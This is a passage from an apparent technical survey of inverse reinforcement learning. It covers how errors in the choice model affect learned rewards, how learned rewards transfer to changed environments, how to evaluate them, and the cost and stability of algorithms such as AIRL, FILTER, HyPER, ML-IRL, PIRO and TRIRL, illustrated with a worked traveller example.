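Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper asks which errors in the choice model are harmless. Let $f$ be the model that the learner assumes and $g$ the rule that the expert really follows. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at some reward $\hat r$ for which $f(\hat r)=g(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. The error is harmless if $\hat r$ always ranks policies as $r^*$ does. For a model such as soft-optimality, which gets the ranking right when it is correct, Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when

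$$g(r)=f(t(r))$$

for some change of reward $t$ that preserves the ranking. In other words, the expert must behave as the learner expects, but for an equivalent reward.

A learner can assume the wrong temperature and still rank policies correctly. If the expert's temperature is twice what the learner assumes, the expert behaves like one with the assumed temperature and half the reward. The learner therefore infers rewards that are half as large as they should be, but halving every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies.

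A slightly wrong discount factor does not pass. Suppose the traveller's real discount factor is 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9. The detour is really worth 0.89 × 2 = 1.78, which is 0.78 more than the direct move, and the traveller's choices reveal this difference. The learner then accepts any reward for which

$$r_{\text{detour}}+0.9\,r_B-r_{\text{direct}}=0.78.$$

One of these rewards gives 1 for the direct move, −88.22 for the detour and 100 for B. It reproduces the traveller's behaviour when the discount factor is 0.9. With the correct factor of 0.89, the detour returns −88.22 + 89 = 0.78, less than the 1 for the direct move, so the learned reward favours the wrong route. The error in the discount factor is tiny, but shaping the reward can magnify it without limit. A learner that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to choose this one, although the demonstrations don't rule it out.

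*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large such errors can be. Arora and Doshi pointed out that comparing rewards number by number is a poor test, so Skalse and Abate first replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. They then scale each nonzero result to length one and take half the ordinary distance between the two results. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 when they are exact opposites. In the example with the wrong discount factor, where the map offers only one real choice, the learned reward is at distance 1 from the true reward.

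A choice model is *$\epsilon$-robust* to a particular error if the learned reward is always within distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. Skalse and Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions for this that cover optimality, soft-optimality and many other models. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to errors in the choice model, since a very mild one can lead to a very large error in the reward. This limits what a learner can be sure of, but it does not imply that the typical error is large. How often large errors occur depends on which feasible rewards an algorithm tends to select, which these theorems do not address.

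Another kind of error is to be wrong about which options the expert had. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found cases where this had catastrophic effects on the learned reward. The three-trajectory example in the previous section had a mild version of this problem, where adding a fourth option that the expert could have taken changed the sign of a weight.

A badly wrong reward can still be good enough for imitation. A learner that used the reward with 100 for B and a discount factor of 0.9 would take the detour as often as the traveller does.

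## Using a learned reward in a new environment

The usual argument for learning a reward instead of copying a policy is that the reward still applies when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adapt their decisions to the rules they face, so economists cannot predict the effect of a new rule by extrapolating from decisions made under the old one. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Tobin tax, a tax on financial transactions. To predict what the tax would do, we need to know what investors want from trading as well as how they trade today.

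A learned reward is useful in a new environment only if it is close enough to the true reward, and many rewards that explain the behaviour in the old environment are not close enough.

### The detour on a changed map

Suppose the traveller's detour now reaches B only half the time and otherwise ends the trip. Under the true reward, the detour returns 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9 and the direct move returns 1, so the traveller should now go direct. The shaped reward, with 4.5 for the detour and −3 at B, gives the detour a return of 4.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 3.15, so a planner using the shaped reward would still take the detour.

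On the old map, a loss at B always cancelled the bonus for taking the detour, but on the new map the traveller collects the bonus every time and suffers the loss only half the time. If the learner had attached the bonus to arriving at B, a failed detour would earn nothing, and the return would be 0.5 × (4.5 − 2.7) = 0.9, which is correct. The demonstrations could not show whether the bonus belonged to taking the detour or to arriving at B, because every detour in them reached B.

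The table shows how much better the detour is than the direct move under the four rewards from the previous section. A positive number means the detour is better. Besides the halved detour, the table includes a more impatient traveller, with a discount factor of 0.4, and a toll of 1 on the detour.

| Reward | Old map | Detour works half the time | Discount factor 0.4 | Toll of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
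| True | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shaped | 0.8 | 2.15 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Log of the policy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Largest margin | 2.9 | 2.45 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The shaped reward and the log of the policy still work when the toll is added, because both give the correct difference in value between any two policies as long as the map and the discount factor stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this also holds when some options are removed, for example when a clinic restricts the treatments it offers. This generally stops being true when the transitions or the discount factor change. The largest-margin reward gets even the toll wrong, because it fits an optimal expert, whose choices show that the detour is better but not that a toll of 1 would outweigh its advantage.

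When the log of the policy is used as the reward, the detour's lead stays at 0.8 however the map or discount factor changes. This is because the soft value of every state is zero under this reward, whatever the transitions are. A soft-optimal learner will therefore repeat the old policy in any environment, so using this reward amounts to behavioural cloning.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

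Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to separate the reward from the shaping during training. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the classifier

$$D=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f}},\qquad f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. Training works as in generative adversarial imitation learning, with the classifier's log-odds as the reward for the policy step. These log-odds equal $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so the learner maximises $f$ plus entropy.

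When the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere, so $f=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. If $f$ could be any function of state and action, the method would end with the log of the expert's policy. Splitting $f$ into two parts, $g$ and $h$, is meant to prevent this. The function $h$ absorbs the shaping, and after training the learner keeps only $g$, which cannot depend on the action.

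The restriction helps because most shaping would make the reward depend on the action. In a deterministic environment, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action only if all the states reachable from $s$ in one step have the same potential. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If chains of links connect all the states, the potential must be constant, and $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

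A board game in which each move goes to an adjacent square shows what can go wrong without those chains. Every move takes the player from white to black or back, so no chain connects the two colours. With a discount factor of 0.9, we could add 1.9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1.9 from every black one. Every route starting on white would then gain 1.9 − 0.9 × 1.9 + … = 1, and every route starting on black would lose 1, so the player's choices would not change. But if a new version of the game allowed diagonal moves, a learner with this reward would have a reason to stay on white squares. Letting the player stay put in the original game would link the colours and remove the ambiguity.

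*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests transfer in two simulated tasks. In a small maze, the agent had to go around the left side of a wall during training and the right side during the test. In the other task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. They trained a new policy on each learned reward in the changed environment and scored the policy with the true reward. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

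| What was transferred | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Learned reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Learned reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy from adversarial imitation | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The state-only reward worked nearly as well as the true one in the maze. The damaged ant used it to learn to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, though it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. The other methods failed in both tasks. The differences are large, but both tasks suit the method, because the reward for reaching a place or moving forwards depends little on which action achieves it.

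According to Kang, the theoretical claim assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, the chains of links cover every state, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. Random transitions are a problem because only the *expected* potential has to be the same for every action. One action might lead to a state with potential 1, and another to a state with potential 0 or 2, with equal probability. The expected shaping would then be the same for both actions even though the potential is not constant. The proof by Fu and colleagues overlooks this possibility. Kang notes that a later variant replaces $h(s')$ with its expected value under a learned model of the transitions. This makes the classifier consistent with random transitions but does not remove the ambiguity.

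The restriction to state-only rewards can also produce a wrong answer by itself. The traveller's true reward depends on the action, since the direct move gives a reward of 1 and the detour gives none. A state-only learner would have to attribute the detour's entire lead of 0.8 to the reward at B, which it would estimate as 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 instead of 2. On the changed map, it would then favour the detour by 0.4, although the direct move is better by 0.1. The restriction can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a standard running task, the state-only version scored 892, the version that could use actions scored 1,840, and the expert scored 1,811.

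### Watching the expert in more than one environment

A learner can allow rewards to depend on actions if it sees the same preferences at work in different circumstances. On the old map, a soft-optimal traveller takes the detour 69 per cent of the time, and on the changed map 47.5 per cent. These choice probabilities correspond to leads of 0.8 and −0.1, so

$$r_{\text{detour}}+0.9\,r_B-r_{\text{direct}}=0.8,\qquad r_{\text{detour}}+0.45\,r_B-r_{\text{direct}}=-0.1 .$$

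Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.45\,r_B=0.9$, so the reward at B is 2, and the direct move gives 1 more reward than the detour. Finding these values requires both maps. Only a constant added to both moves at A remains undetermined, and it doesn't affect the choice between them.

Cao and colleagues proved that an expert's behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple way to see when two environments are too similar. The reward can't be identified this way if one potential in the first environment and another in the second would change it in exactly the same way.

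Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a computer can carry out. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the discount factors. Stack the blocks for all $k$ actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1,$$

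where $n$ is the number of states. The matrix has $2n$ columns, one for each state's potential in each environment. A rank of $2n-1$ means that only one combination of potentials escapes detection, and that combination adds a constant to the reward.

The environments can be identical if the experts have different discount factors. A traveller with a discount factor of 0.5 would take the detour half the time on the old map, and comparing this traveller's choices with the original traveller's again gives a reward of 2 at B. In this case, the test is whether a constant is the only potential with the same expected next value under every action. The same condition determines whether a single expert is enough to identify a state-only reward.

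These results all assume that the experts share one reward and that the learner knows their discount factors and the transition probabilities. If the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, tiny errors can change the rank and make it misleading, so Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for this case.

They also prove that some rewards cannot be identified however many experts we watch. This happens when part of the state, such as the weather or a share price, changes regardless of what anyone does. Suppose some drivers enjoy sunshine. They get the same amount whichever road they take, so we cannot infer this preference from their routes. This doesn't matter while drivers cannot influence the weather they drive in, but it would matter if we used the learned reward to decide whether to recommend a sunnier city.

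### Known rewards for an anchor action

The reference actions that economists use for normalisation can also make a reward transferable, provided that their rewards are known and not just set by convention. If we know the reward of one such *anchor action* in every state, we can calculate all the other rewards from the expert's policy. Kang gives the proof, which goes back to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Writing $a_s$ for the anchor action in state $s$, the formula for a soft-optimal policy gives

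$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

$V$ is the only unknown on the right-hand side, and the equation has only one solution. After solving for $V$, we can compute the remaining rewards using the previous section's formula for the reward of a soft-optimal expert.

For the traveller, suppose we know that the direct move has reward 1 and the only move at B has reward 2. Then $V(B)=2$ and $V(A)=1-\log 0.31=2.17$. The detour's reward is $\log 0.69+2.17-0.9\times2=0$, which is correct.

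This works only if the anchor values are true. Setting both anchors to zero, as in the previous section, fits the old behaviour equally well, but on the changed map we would wrongly favour the detour by 0.8. Van der Laan and colleagues relax the requirement slightly. They need only the average reward in each state under some reference policy, which a researcher might estimate from a separate data set that does record rewards.

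### Choosing the most informative environments

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, while changing the friction of an object or the layout of a simulated road may be easy. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration from a fixed list. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature.

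For each environment $P$, the learner calculates an information matrix $M_P$, which measures how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the reward weights changed slightly in any given direction. If a change in the weights amounts to potential shaping, or affects only unreachable states, behaviour does not change and the information is zero. The learner adds up the matrices for the environments it has already used to get a total $M$. In the experiments, it then picks the environment that maximises

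$$\log\det\!\big(I+M^{-1/2}M_P\,M^{-1/2}\big).$$

This is the increase in the log-determinant of $M$. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible rewards, so the rule favours environments that reduce the uncertainty left by earlier demonstrations. Since $M_P$ depends on the unknown reward, the learner uses its current estimate. The full method first visits the environments in turn until that estimate is good enough to guide the choice.

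We can apply the same measure to the traveller. Suppose we raise the reward at B by 1 and lower the detour's by 0.9. On the old map the two changes cancel, so watching the traveller there gives no information about whether to make them. A map where the detour reaches B half the time gives 0.05 units of information, and one where it never reaches B gives 0.16. The last map is the most useful of the three because the traveller's choices there show how much they like the detour for its own sake.

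Villin and colleagues found something similar in experiments with mazes. Each set contained 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, with rewards for waiting at any of three goals, and walls blocked every goal in about a third of them. The learner often chose these unsolvable mazes. In an open maze with unreachable goals, the expert wanders at random, which shows the learner that all the other squares are equally good. When the learner chose its mazes from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

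Another experiment used random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best possible value in any of the new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly diverse" sets, all pairs of environments differed by a similar amount, while in the "unevenly diverse" sets, some environments were much more distinctive than others.

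| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Generative adversarial imitation, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In the evenly diverse sets, most of the benefit came from using several environments, and choosing them actively added little. Active choice helped much more when a few environments held most of the information. The table also shows that rewards do not always transfer better than policies. With demonstrations from only one environment, inverse reinforcement learning did worse than behavioural cloning in both kinds of set.

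The paper proves that, after the warm-up, the shortfall across the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent directions of the reward the listed environments can reveal, not on how many environments are listed. In other environments, directions that no listed environment reveals add an error that more demonstrations cannot reduce. The guarantee does not cover the version without a warm-up, although that version did best. All the experiments used small problems that a computer can solve exactly, with simulated experts who behaved just as the learner assumed. Real people would add an error that depends on how far their behavior departs from this assumption.

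### How to judge a learned reward

Researchers often judge a learned reward by training a policy on it in the original environment and checking that the policy earns as much as the expert. This is weak evidence about the reward, because the shaped reward would pass the test, and so would the log of the policy, which contains no information about what the expert would do elsewhere.

Experiments by Fu and colleagues show that performance in the original environment can be a misleading guide to how well a method transfers. On a standard version of the ant task, adversarial imitation scored 1,359, the learned reward that could depend on actions scored 1,239, and the state-only reward scored 1,089. When the researchers disabled two of the ant's legs to test transfer, the order reversed, with the state-only reward scoring highest and adversarial imitation lowest.

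A better test is to train a new policy on the learned reward in a changed environment and measure its shortfall under the true reward. Training another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm, as Fu and colleagues did, helps show whether a low score comes from the learned reward or the training algorithm. This test covers only the environments that someone thought to try. It also requires the true reward, which is usually available only in simulation. With human experts, one can instead collect new demonstrations in the changed environment and check whether the learned reward predicts them.

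Comparing the rewards directly avoids retraining, but the result depends on the environment used for the comparison. The distance that Skalse and Abate use ignores potential shaping, which depends on the transitions. On the old map, the distance between the traveller's true and shaped rewards is 0, because they rank all policies identically. On the changed map it is 1, the maximum, because they rank the options differently at the only choice. Such a distance is therefore informative about transfer only if we calculate it with the transitions and discount factor of the environment where we plan to use the reward.

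Villin and colleagues also report an error measure that ignores only an added constant. This stricter standard counts shaping as a mistake even where it would be harmless. It suits a reward that must work in environments not yet specified, but it is too strict for one that will only guide a learner on the original map.

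## The cost and instability of the loop

The standard loop trains a policy after every reward step, and each time this means solving a full reinforcement learning problem. This is feasible in a small environment. The earlier example needed about 460 sweeps through the states for each reward, so 30 rounds of the loop would take about 14,000. But no computer can sweep through every position of a robot's joints, so for a robot the policy step has to learn by trial and error.

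### Why the policy step has to explore

Suppose a trip has 20 forks in the road, with a choice of left or right at each. The trip can end in about a million places, and the current reward is zero in all but one of them. A learner that doesn't know which one must try about half a million routes on average before it finds any reward. With 30 forks, it must try about half a billion. If the next reward step moves the reward somewhere else, the learner must start searching again.

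Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, on some tasks with $|\mathcal A|$ actions and $T$ steps, the standard loop needs a number of interactions that grows as $|\mathcal A|^T$ before the learner's shortfall from the expert is less than half of the best possible value. Most practical rewards are easier to find. A robot that walks slightly further usually earns slightly more, so its early attempts already show how to improve.

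Much of the search is also unnecessary, because the demonstrations show where a good route lies. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a tree in which the expert turns left at every fork. The usual policy step doesn't use the demonstrations to guide its search and looks for the best possible policy, although the learner only needs to do as well as the expert.

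Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a guarantee. The no-regret argument given earlier uses the optimality of each policy only to conclude that it scores at least as well as the expert under the current reward. An optimal policy often scores much better than that. In the three-policy example, A scored 8 under the first weights and the expert scored 5. Suppose that over $N$ rounds the learner's policies fall short of the expert by at most $E_N$ in total, when we score each policy with the reward of its own round. If the reward player's regret is $R_N$, the mixture $\bar\pi$ of all the policies satisfies

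$$V_r(\pi_E)-V_r(\bar\pi)\;\le\;\frac{E_N+R_N}{N}$$

under the true reward $r$. The policy step therefore only has to keep up with the expert on average, which makes it possible to use the demonstrations as a guide.

### Training from the expert's states

One way to use them is to start the learner in states that the expert visited. Each round of the method that Swamy and colleagues call no-regret moment matching works as follows:

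1. Pick a random time $t$ and place the learner in a state that the expert reached at time $t$.
2. Take a random action, then follow the current policy to the end of the task.
3. Record the total reward, and update the policy to favour actions that led to high totals.
4. Revise the reward by comparing whole trajectories of the learner and the expert.

The learner no longer has to find the good states by itself. For a fixed accuracy, the number of interactions per round grows as $T^3|\mathcal A|^2$, so doubling the task length $T$ multiplies the number of interactions by eight, whereas in the tree it squares the number of places to search.

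The drawback is that the learner gets little practice in recovering from its own early mistakes. Its shortfall can grow as $T^2$, as with behavioural cloning, and Swamy and colleagues show that some tasks reach this bound. The method still improves on cloning because running the policy to the end shows which mistakes lose the most reward. In one of their examples, the learner moves along three rows and must stay out of the bottom one, while the expert always stays in the middle. If the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, moving up on the first step leaves room for the slip. Cloning copies the expert's first move, so a slip puts it in the bottom row and it loses reward for the rest of the task.

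A practical version, FILTER, starts the learner from an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and from the normal starting point otherwise. It was tested on simulated robots with 25 demonstrations, and the simulator sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one. FILTER found good policies much faster than the standard loop in four of the five environments, which included two mazes. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 worked best for walking and running, and 1 worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder. The method needs a simulator that can place the learner in any state, because a real robot cannot be started mid-stride at full speed.

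Ren and colleagues avoid this requirement by combining the learner's experience with the expert's demonstrations. Their first algorithm, HyPE, estimates action values from equal amounts of each, so the learner has examples of good behaviour from the start. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) does the same and also uses the expert's next action to estimate the value of an expert state, because the learner's choice there may still be poor. With expert data mixed in, the learner in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reached 90 per cent of the expert's performance on four robot tasks after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps.

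The second algorithm, HyPER, learns a model of the environment from the mixed data and trains the policy inside that model, where it can start from any expert state. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the hardest test was a large maze that a four-legged robot had to cross. FILTER and the other interactive baselines earned no reward. HyPE earned some, but less than behavioural cloning. HyPER did better than cloning, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed when HyPE could also start from expert states. FILTER had succeeded in mazes before, but the paper explains that the strongest results from 2023 had also used mixed data.

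All these experiments measured how well the policy imitates the expert, so they provide little evidence about the reward. The theory is also a reason for caution, because if the policy step only has to match the expert, other policies may score far higher under the final reward. The learner may have missed these policies because its training kept it near the expert's states, but a new learner trained from scratch could find them.

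### One policy update per reward update

Another way to save time is to stop the policy step early. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) improves the policy once, revises the reward once, and repeats. The policy update estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action under the current reward and policy, then makes each action's probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. The reward update follows the likelihood gradient described earlier, estimated from one expert trajectory and one learner trajectory.

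The danger is that this gradient needs the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, and the learner has only a rough approximation of it. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the action values at round $k$, and let $\theta_k$ be the reward's parameters. Zeng and colleagues show that

$$e_k\;\le\;\gamma\,e_{k-1}+2L\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the values change with the parameters. A policy update shrinks the old error by a factor of $\gamma$, and a reward update adds some new error. If every reward update has length at most $\delta$, the error settles at or below $2L\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200L\delta$ for a discount factor of 0.99. The policy lags behind the reward, but the lag is small if the reward moves slowly enough.

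For a run of $K$ rounds, Zeng and colleagues use a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ for the reward updates, and the average squared gradient shrinks at the same rate. When the reward is linear in the features, a point with zero gradient gives the best possible fit to the demonstrations, but with a neural network reward the algorithm may stop at a poor local solution.

In tests with a single demonstration on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the method scored 4,984 on a four-legged "ant" and 5,241 on a humanoid. The experts scored 5,926 and 5,351, and generative adversarial imitation learning scored 1,154 and 3,016. The paper also tested the learned reward by using it to train a new policy for the ant with two disabled legs. That policy scored 188, compared with 320 for one trained on the true reward and 130 for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The learned reward can therefore train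 a new policy from scratch, even for a different body, but it is clearly worse than the true reward.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* that the 2022 proof assumes accurate action values, which nobody has in a large problem. Their first remedy takes $k+2$ learning steps on the values before reward update $k$, or about half a million steps for 1,000 reward updates. Their second takes only one step before each reward update but uses different step sizes for the values and the reward, so that the values converge faster than the reward changes.

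The single-step version finds a globally optimal reward, up to an error $\epsilon$, in a number of steps proportional to $\epsilon^{-8}$. The proof relies on very wide two-layer networks, which change little during training and behave almost like linear functions of their parameters, so the problem resembles the linear case again. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of steps by 256, so the guarantee is a weak guide to running time. The reward is globally optimal in how well it fits the demonstrations, so it can still differ from the expert's own reward by potential shaping.

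### Why adversarial training oscillates

Adversarial imitation also takes small steps with both players, but it is much less stable. A two-player game with one decision shows why. An expert takes the left road on half of all trips and the right road on the other half. The learner goes left with probability $p$. The reward player sets a reward $w$ for going left, and going right earns nothing. The learner's lead over the expert is $w(p-\tfrac12)$, which the policy player tries to raise and the reward player tries to lower. Suppose both take gradient steps of size 0.5 at the same time:

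$$p\leftarrow p+0.5\,w,\qquad w\leftarrow w-0.5\,(p-\tfrac12).$$

The solution is $p=\tfrac12$ and $w=0$. The table starts from $p=0.7$.

| Round | Probability of going left | Reward for going left | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.65 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.30 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.13 | −0.14 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The learner goes left too often at first, so the reward for going left becomes negative. By the time $p$ reaches one half, the reward is still strongly negative and pushes the learner past the solution. The reward must then turn positive to bring the learner back. Each round multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $1+0.5^2=1.25$, so the learner and the reward spiral outwards. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

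Training the policy to optimality in each round does not help by itself, because $p$ would jump between 0 and 1 whenever $w$ changed sign. If the policy is instead soft-optimal, $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$ and every reward step moves $w$ closer to zero. Starting again from $p=0.7$, the probability of going left falls steadily to 0.57 after eight rounds, without overshooting. The method of Zeng and colleagues keeps its policy close to this soft-optimal response, so it has to change the reward slowly.

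Ren and colleagues observed something similar to the spiral in simulated robots. During the first 100,000 interactions of adversarial training, the learner kept improving on the current reward, but the reward player kept finding new rewards that separated the learner from the expert. The classifier causes another problem. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the classifier's score is only a local correction to the current policy, and that adversarial methods typically fail if the classifier becomes perfect. Engineers therefore have to balance the two players' training carefully for each task.

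### Limiting how far the reward or policy moves

Two recent methods try to ensure that every round makes progress. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit the change in the reward. Let $\ell(r)$ be the log-likelihood of the demonstrations if the expert is soft-optimal for $r$, and let $\pi$ be the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. For a new reward $r'$ that differs from $r$ by at most $\epsilon$ anywhere, they prove that

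$$\ell(r')\;\ge\;\ell(r)+\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E-\rho_\pi\big)\big(r'-r\big)-C\epsilon .$$

The sum is the improvement we would expect if the learner's policy stayed the same, and $C\epsilon$ accounts for the change in the policy. If every reward step maximises the right-hand side, the likelihood never falls.

However, this guarantee does not ensure progress. Each occupancy measure adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the sum can be at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The constant $C$ is at least $2|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, which makes the penalty larger than any possible gain. The right-hand side is therefore highest when the reward doesn't change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often large enough to make the reward updates far too small.

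The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient. It raises the coefficient when the reward changes by more than a target amount and lowers it when the reward changes by less. It also runs several rounds of policy training before each set of reward updates. This version has no proof of steady improvement, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

With one demonstration per task, PIRO scored 5,967 on the ant and 5,955 on the humanoid, slightly more than the experts, whereas the method of Zeng and colleagues scored 5,383 and 5,573. In the largest of three mazes, PIRO scored 8.8, the expert 11.5 and the next-best method 3.4. PIRO did much worse on a task with a robot hand and a pen, scoring 254 against the expert's 1,063. Its stability also comes with slower iterations, which took 96 to 178 seconds each, compared with 3 to 14 for generative adversarial imitation.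 The researchers also added wind to a lunar-landing game and used PIRO's learned reward there. The resulting policy landed successfully in most of the cases they show.

The algorithm of Diwan and colleagues, TRIRL, limits the change in the policy instead and then corrects the reward to match. Suppose $\pi_i$ is soft-optimal for the current reward $r_i$, and the reward step proposes a new reward $\tilde r$. Training a policy to full optimality on $\tilde r$ would be expensive, so the policy step searches only in a *trust region*, a set of policies close to $\pi_i$. This is equivalent to adding a penalty with some weight $\eta$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_i$. At each step, the policy then maximises the average of

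$$\tilde r-\log\pi-\eta\,(\log\pi-\log\pi_i)=(1+\eta)\left[\frac{\tilde r+\eta\log\pi_i}{1+\eta}-\log\pi\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is an ordinary reward plus entropy. The new policy is therefore fully soft-optimal for the reward $(\tilde r+\eta\log\pi_i)/(1+\eta)$. Because $\pi_i$ is soft-optimal for $r_i$, its logarithm equals $r_i$ up to potential shaping, and we can replace one with the other. The result is

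$$r_{i+1}=r_i+\frac{\tilde r-r_i}{1+\eta}.$$

A local search that takes little compute has produced a policy that is globally soft-optimal for a smaller reward step in the same direction. Suppose the current reward is equal for two roads and the proposed reward is 2 higher for the left road. A full policy step would make the learner go left 88 per cent of the time. With $\eta=3$, the limited step gives 62 per cent, which is the soft-optimal response to a lead of 0.5. TRIRL then sets the left road's lead to 0.5, so the policy and reward match again.

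TRIRL gets its proposed reward from a classifier. It moves the old reward part of the way towards this proposal, $\beta\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, rather than using the classifier's score directly. Here $\beta$ is a weight on matching the expert, and $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. With a finite $\beta$, the learner never quite matches the expert, and the final reward is $\beta$ times the remaining mismatch. Unlike an adversarial classifier's signal, this reward does not disappear. TRIRL also benefits from an accurate classifier, since it needs the true ratio of the two occupancy measures.

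In theory, every round brings the learner closer to the expert, provided that the classifier estimates the ratio exactly and the policy step finds the best policy in the trust region. Neither condition holds exactly with neural networks. The version that did best in most tests also departs slightly from the theory, because it enforces the trust region separately in every state. Even a perfect run would not determine which of the feasible rewards is the expert's own.

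Diwan and colleagues froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it from a different random start, to test whether the reward works for training from scratch. In the table, a score of 1 equals the expert's performance.

| Task | TRIRL, original policy | TRIRL, new policy | Adversarial method, original policy | Adversarial method, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
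| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

The adversarial method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, produced moderately good policies on the ant and the hopper, but its frozen rewards were almost useless for training a new policy. TRIRL's rewards kept most of their value, though they lost about 30 per cent on the ant. They also worked in some changed environments. A new policy scored 0.96 in a flipped maze and 0.63 when a wind blew against the half-cheetah, but only 0.30 under Martian gravity.

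### Learning a reward without the loop

IQ-Learn, a 2021 method, avoids alternating between reward and policy by learning only the soft action values $Q$. These determine both the soft-optimal policy and, through the soft Bellman equation, the reward, so a single optimisation can replace the game. The policies can be good, but the reward is less reliable. Calculating it requires the transition probabilities, and any error in $Q$ carries over into the reward. When Zeng and colleagues trained a policy for the disabled ant on IQ-Learn's reward, the policy scored −1, compared with 188 for their own method.

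*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the process into stages. It starts from a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into the expert's actions. The network learns which small change to an action would make that action more typical of the expert. The direction of this change is given by the gradient of $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ with respect to the action. For a soft-optimal expert with temperature 1, $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Since $V(s)$ does not depend on the action, this gradient equals the gradient of $Q$.

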